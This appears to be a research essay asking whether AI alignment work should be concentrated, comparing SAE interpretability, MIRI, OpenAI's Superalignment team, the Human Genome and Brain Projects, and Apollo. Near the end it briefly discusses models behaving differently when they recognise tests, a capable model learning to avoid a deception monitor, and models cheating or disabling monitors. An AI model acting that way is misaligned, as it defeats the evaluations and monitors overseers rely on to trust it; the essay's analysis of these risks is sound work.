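Discovering that SAEs were disappointing required training good ones on a capable model and comparing them with other methods. Concentration clearly helped with the training. Before Google released Gemma Scope, a free set of SAEs, in August 2024, most outside groups could test SAEs only on small models, and supporters could reasonably have responded to poor results by saying that SAEs would do better on larger models. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope and published their results six months after its release. A field of small, separate teams might have taken much longer to get those results.

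But a more dispersed field would probably have made the comparisons sooner once the SAEs existed. Linear probes were familiar and took little compute, and Casper had publicly asked for this kind of test in May 2024, but most people who knew how to use SAEs were busy improving them. Someone who had spent years on probes would have had an obvious reason to run the comparison and would have gained from the result. The work did not need a large team. Two researchers, Chaudhary and Geiger, produced one of the two early negative results that Kantamneni's group knew of.

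By 2024, many groups were working on SAEs, but most of them used the same measures. The field needed people with a different idea of success, and more teams alone would not have helped.

A rough calculation shows that such people would have used much less time than they could have saved. Suppose 75 people were working on SAEs, the middle of Arb Research's range for 2025, and an earlier comparison would have led half of them to move to other work six months sooner. That would have freed about 19 person-years. Five people spending three months on the comparison would have used 1.25 person-years, so it would have been worth running even with a one in ten chance of having that effect.

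None of this shows that taking up SAEs was a mistake. If a researcher in 2023 had given them a 20% chance of transforming interpretability, she should have expected them to fall short, but the attempt could still have been worthwhile. The avoidable mistake was to keep expanding the work for so long without asking what it was good for.

The 18-month figure also describes one team better than the field. Arb Research listed 44 outputs under sparse coding for a year that fell mostly after Google DeepMind's announcement. Some may have been criticisms of SAEs, but many researchers evidently kept working on them. Google itself released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

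Other researchers may have abandoned SAEs too quickly. agarriga now meets researchers who tell him that SAEs don't work and that he should study something else, which he considers an overcorrection. He thinks SAEs are still the best available way to break activations into concepts, and he proposes specific improvements, such as using the earlier words in a text to decide which features should be active. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, draws different lessons from the same limitations, suggesting either rethinking the basic units of a network's computation or questioning and editing models in ordinary language.

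If everyone abandoned SAEs because they had gone out of fashion, nobody would find out whether agarriga's improvements work. The improvements should be easier to test now than in 2024, because researchers can start with the tasks on which SAEs did worse than linear probes.

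## How have other large coordinated projects turned out?

Nobody planned the concentration on SAEs. Researchers in many organisations made similar choices, and no one had the authority to redirect them all. A funder who wanted to concentrate the field on purpose would more likely back one organisation, give it a goal and let it divide up the work. Alignment has had at least two projects of this kind, and biology has had much larger ones.

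### MIRI's early dominance

The non-profit MIRI set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that its founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

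According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford did almost all the AI safety work in 2014, and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes and total spending had risen to about $6.6 million. MIRI's budget was then $1.75 million, or 27% of the total, and it still had the largest research group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second, with three or four people. AI Impacts wanted more researchers to develop other agendas, for the sake of diversity.

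A group of seven provides little evidence about the benefits of scale. MIRI's next project is a better test, because MIRI designed it to grow. Before then, MIRI knew how to speed up its work only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. In the *2018 Update* (2018), Soares and colleagues announced research directions that could also make good use of excellent engineers. They hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce errors. The alternative would produce systems people could understand from the start.

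MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results, partly because it worried that a better understanding of alignment could help other people build more powerful AI. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they thought more freely in closed meetings. They also expected half-formed ideas to be of little use to outsiders, and wanted to spend their time doing research instead of explaining it. MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting people, raising money and getting useful criticism would be harder, and other researchers would learn less from its work. It still thought the policy would speed up its research.

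Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year, more than four times its 2016 budget. Soares didn't know whether his team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments.

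One critic later called MIRI a central point of failure. The critic argued that MIRI had been the default choice for a decade for anyone who wanted to donate to alignment or work on it, yet nobody outside really knew what it had tried or why its attempts had failed. Other researchers therefore had to risk repeating its mistakes or take its conclusions on trust. They might also hesitate to suggest an unusual idea in case MIRI had already tried it in secret.

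The complaint about learning seems right. Soares's three explanations have very different implications. Another team should perhaps try again if the execution was at fault, but not if the theory was. Outsiders can't judge between the explanations without seeing the work. By contrast, when Google DeepMind gave up on SAEs, it published its data and methods in enough detail for other researchers to dispute its conclusions and propose improvements.

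The complaint about MIRI's dominance is more dated. MIRI had only about a quarter of the field's funding by 2016, and it kept publishing some theoretical work even after 2018. The critic also thought the newer organisations shared similar assumptions, mostly about current machine learning. A reader replied that MIRI's theory and Anthropic's interpretability work were wildly different, and the critic partly agreed.

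The critic suggested that MIRI could have remained one organization but housed several small teams with different approaches, which would share their work with one another but not with the public. MIRI considered something similar in 2020, when it said it might become a home for diverse research approaches. Its managers would still have decided which approaches to keep.

After ChatGPT's release, MIRI found the public and politicians more receptive to its warnings than it had expected, and it no longer thought alignment research would succeed in time. In 2023 it began working for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes a communications team, a governance team and a small amount of alignment research, with total spending of about $7.1 million for the year.

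In the discussion of that fundraiser, a potential donor asked which past projects had succeeded and what they had cost. An employee, speaking personally, praised MIRI's early theoretical work but said that an ambitious research push with many people in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. That push may have been a later stage of the 2017 project or something else. The employee still thought it had been the right bet, but added that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often than larger or vaguer ones.

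MIRI is a poor example of lock-in, since it abandoned its main project after about three years. The field also survived the failure fairly easily, because by 2020 several companies and universities had their own groups, as AI Impacts had hoped they would. If MIRI and the Oxford institute had still been doing nearly all the work, most technical alignment research would have lost its direction at once.

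### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI bet on one plan with its Superalignment project, which it announced in July 2023. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies of it. *Introducing Superalignment* divides the work into finding a training method that scales, checking the resulting model, and testing the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks detect them. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, and was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort" could solve the problem.

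The team's first major paper was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues, in December 2023. The researchers measured how much of a strong model's ability survives weaker supervision as

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, a version of GPT-4 with a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The researchers got this result by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers when it disagreed with the supervisor. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to real alignment training.

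In June 2024, OpenAI also published work on SAEs, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, which reports 16 million features, many of them interpretable. Willison notes in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the paper's nine authors include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team and had both just left the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were therefore all scaling up the same interpretability method at about the same time.

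The team no longer existed by the time the SAE paper came out. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024).

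OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20% of the company's compute, according to half a dozen anonymous sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Nobody had told the team how the company would calculate the share, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, a decision that was soon reversed. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

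OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so the details come from only one side. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Gavin's figure of $100 million is therefore the amount promised, and probably not what the team could use.

This history is very weak evidence about whether the research plan was sound, because the team had only ten months and much less compute than it expected. It is better evidence about the risk of depending on one backer. In Kahn's account, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's compute, and he stopped taking part after the boardroom dispute. Merging every alignment team at OpenAI into this one would have made the problem worse. Two smaller teams at different companies would at least have had separate budgets.

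The agenda survived the team's closure. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar work, and the company's 2026 study of automated researchers has much the same goal. Other groups have also built on the weak-to-strong experiments. The closure interrupted the work, but what the team had learned remained available because it had published its methods.

### The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

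The usual example of successful concentration in science is the Human Genome Project, which aimed to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical bases in human DNA. Many biologists opposed it at first because they feared it would take money from small laboratories. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, and the project formally began in October 1990.

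Frederick Sanger published a reliable way to sequence DNA in 1977. It was far too slow and expensive for a whole human genome, but researchers knew it worked and could measure how quickly it was getting cheaper. The committee advised them to begin by mapping the genome, improving the technology and sequencing the smaller genomes of simpler organisms. American laboratories did not start pilot projects on human sequencing until 1996. Five large centres in an international group of about 20 eventually did most of the sequencing.

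The groups in the Human Genome Project agreed to release new sequences within 24 hours, so each could use and check the others' work. They also agreed on a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases. If two laboratories disagreed about a stretch of DNA, they could sequence it again. The project finished in April 2003, more than two years early, and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. It had covered about 92% of the genome. The rest was mostly repetitive stretches that the technology of the time could not sequence, and another group completed them in 2022.

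Even the Human Genome Project had a competitor, the company Celera, which announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome faster by breaking all of it into fragments at once and reassembling them by computer. The public project instead began by dividing the genome into large pieces whose positions it knew. Celera also used the public data, so the two efforts were not fully independent. But Celera's challenge led the public project to speed up, and sequencing whole genomes from fragments later became standard.

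Estimates of the Human Genome Project's value are harder to interpret. In 2011 the Battelle Memorial Institute estimated that $3.8 billion of US government spending had helped to generate $796 billion in economic output. The estimate is very generous because it includes much of the later genomics industry and does not subtract what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere. A foundation linked to a maker of sequencing equipment also paid for the study. Medical benefits came more slowly than many supporters had promised. The project succeeded at sequencing the genome but had no comparable plan for curing diseases.

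The European Union's Human Brain Project had a much less definite goal. It began in October 2013 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram and planned to spend about €1.2 billion over ten years. Its best-known aim was to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer, using detailed data about the brain's cells and connections. Researchers could already simulate small pieces of brain tissue, but they disagreed about how much detail a simulation needed and whether there would be enough data.

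In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project, and over 750 people eventually signed it. They said the project was too narrow and had a significant risk of failing. The immediate cause was a decision to drop the cognition research led by Stanislas Dehaene from the core programme. The signatories asked for an independent review and threatened not to apply for the project's funds.

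The project appointed a mediation committee, which reported in March 2015 and largely agreed with the critics. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations and given too much power to a few people, including Markram, who had a role in most of the bodies that were supposed to oversee one another. It recommended restoring the cognition research and concentrating on tools other neuroscientists could use. The project replaced its three-person executive committee and shifted its focus to databases, brain atlases and computing services.

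The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It had spent about €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. In *Nature* that year, Miryam Naddaf credited its more than 500 researchers with detailed maps of the brain and progress on implants that might help blind people, but also reported criticism that the work was too fragmented. A €607 million project should produce something useful, so these results do not show that the money was well spent.

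Besides their budgets, the two projects differed in how easily their progress could be measured. A sequencing team could tell within weeks whether its work was accurate, and a funder could tell how much of the genome remained. The brain researchers had no agreed test of whether a simulation was right. A simulation could have matched the electrical activity of real tissue and still left out something essential to thought. Better management might have prevented the 2014 dispute, but it could not have given the researchers such a test.

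### What large and small teams produce

A few famous projects can't show what large teams usually do. The best-known study of this question is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. To separate work that opens a new direction from work that improves on an existing one, they used a measure that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had developed for patents.

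The measure looks at which earlier sources later authors cite. If a paper replaces what came before it, they should cite it without citing its references. If it extends earlier work, they should tend to cite both. The score is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ later papers cite only the paper in question, nⱼ cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ cite only its references. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced its references, and −1 means that everyone who cited it also cited them. If the three numbers are 60, 20 and 120, the score is 0.2.

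Wu and colleagues found that larger teams produced less disruptive work. As teams grew from one person to 50, the average disruption ranking fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Large teams often produced highly cited work, but it tended to develop recent, already popular ideas, while small teams drew on older and less popular ones. Most of the difference in disruption remained when they compared papers on similar topics, or papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes.

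The comparison within one person's career helps to rule out the explanation that original people prefer small teams, but the projects themselves may also differ. Someone with a strange idea may work on it alone because nobody else believes in it, and may recruit 30 colleagues for an experiment that everyone agrees is worth doing. In that case, splitting the 30 into six small groups would not give each group a strange idea of its own.

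The measure has also had much criticism. One problem is that nₖ depends on how popular the references are. In the example above, if only 20 later papers had cited the references alone, instead of 120, the score would have been 0.4, even though the paper's own citations were the same. Another problem is that if a database has no record of a paper's references, nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score. Holst and colleagues (2024) found that such errors explained much of an apparent decline in disruption across science, which a later study had reported using the same measure.

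Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli tested the finding about team size more directly. Papers with longer reference lists tend to get lower scores, because later authors are more likely to cite at least one of the references. Reference lists have also grown over time. When they allowed for this and other factors, the effect of team size was very small, and above about eight authors, larger teams scored slightly higher.

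The original study is therefore weak evidence that small teams generally produce the new ideas. It also measures the number of authors on a paper, not the number of people on an agenda. A hundred researchers can work on the same agenda in 25 teams of four. Even if Wu and colleagues are right, their result would favour keeping some small teams but would not limit how many researchers should share an agenda.

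### Is alignment more like the Apollo programme?

Supporters of concentration could reply that alignment is an engineering project rather than an attempt to make discoveries. In a forum discussion, one researcher argued that people in the field had paid too much attention to Kuhn's account of immature sciences and too little to complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. Alignment researchers want to produce an extremely capable AI system that is good for humanity and mostly disagree about how to do it, whereas physicists can disagree even about what would count as an explanation.

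The researcher also expected theories about AI systems to look more like biology than physics. If no simple law explains how these systems behave, researchers will do much of their work with only a rough understanding, before they know the exact mechanisms. Engineers are used to working this way. The researcher thought Kuhn's account suited interpretability better than the rest of alignment, and doubted that anyone had tested it systematically against the history of science.

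MIRI had used the moon landing to argue the opposite. It cited a story by Yudkowsky about people who try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. They could build bigger rockets for years without knowing where to point them. On this view, alignment researchers lack basic concepts, and hiring more engineers won't supply them.

In May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon, Apollo's engineers could already use Newton's laws to calculate the path there and the fuel that a given weight would need. The programme cost about $25 billion and employed around 400,000 people at its peak. It landed the first astronauts in July 1969.

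The F-1 engines of the Saturn V rocket tended to develop violent pressure waves that could destroy them in a fraction of a second, and nobody could predict from theory which designs would be safe. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to start the waves, then changed the fuel injectors until the waves died out quickly, which took roughly 2,000 full-scale tests. This supports the engineering comparison, since a large team solved the problem without fully understanding it.

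For more than a year after Kennedy's 1961 speech, NASA considered three plans for reaching the Moon: flying one huge rocket directly there, assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or sending a small lander down from a larger craft in lunar orbit. It chose the last in July 1962, although many of its engineers had at first thought it too dangerous. They could compare the plans because they could estimate how much the hardware for each would weigh and when it might be ready. If NASA had committed to a plan in 1961, it would probably have chosen a worse one.

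The F-1 engine tests worked because the engineers knew what a safe engine would do and could try again after each explosion. The test conditions were also close enough to a real launch for the results to carry over. Alignment has a few problems like this. Chen and colleagues' agents could improve their training methods for days because each attempt received a score. But a model, unlike an engine, may recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

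Dividing the work also requires some knowledge of how the parts will fit together. One Apollo contractor could design a lander while another designed the engines, because each knew the weight and thrust the other had to deliver. Suppose one alignment team builds a monitor that catches 99% of deceptive actions by today's models. A second team can't safely rely on that figure when designing a control system for a more capable future model, because that model might learn to avoid the monitor.

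The table compares what people knew when each project began.

| Project | How they would recognise success | What they knew about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | A sequence with at most one error in 10,000 bases | It worked but had to become much cheaper |
| Apollo | Astronauts land on the Moon and return alive | The physics, but not how to build some of the parts |
| Human Brain Project | No agreed test of whether a simulated brain was right | It could simulate small pieces of tissue |
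| MIRI's 2017 research | Clearer concepts, which MIRI judged mostly by abstract argument | Promising intuitions, most of them unpublished |
| Superalignment | An AI system that does alignment research and can be trusted | Early experiments on much weaker models |

The researcher who proposed the Apollo comparison is right that alignment has a practical goal. But "good for humanity" is much less precise than a safe return from the Moon, and people who accept that goal may still disagree about whether a system meets it. The comparison works best for smaller goals that researchers can define and test now, such as stopping a model from cheating in a particular way or catching known attempts to disable a monitor. A large engineering team could make rapid progress on these, but its success would not show that the same methods will work on systems that don't exist yet.

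NASA also had time to recover from mistakes during Apollo. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft before flying a crew again in October 1968. Alignment researchers can likewise learn from failures in today's models, provided someone notices them. But if a far more capable system could cause irreversible harm the first time its alignment failed, they would have to prevent that failure on the first attempt.
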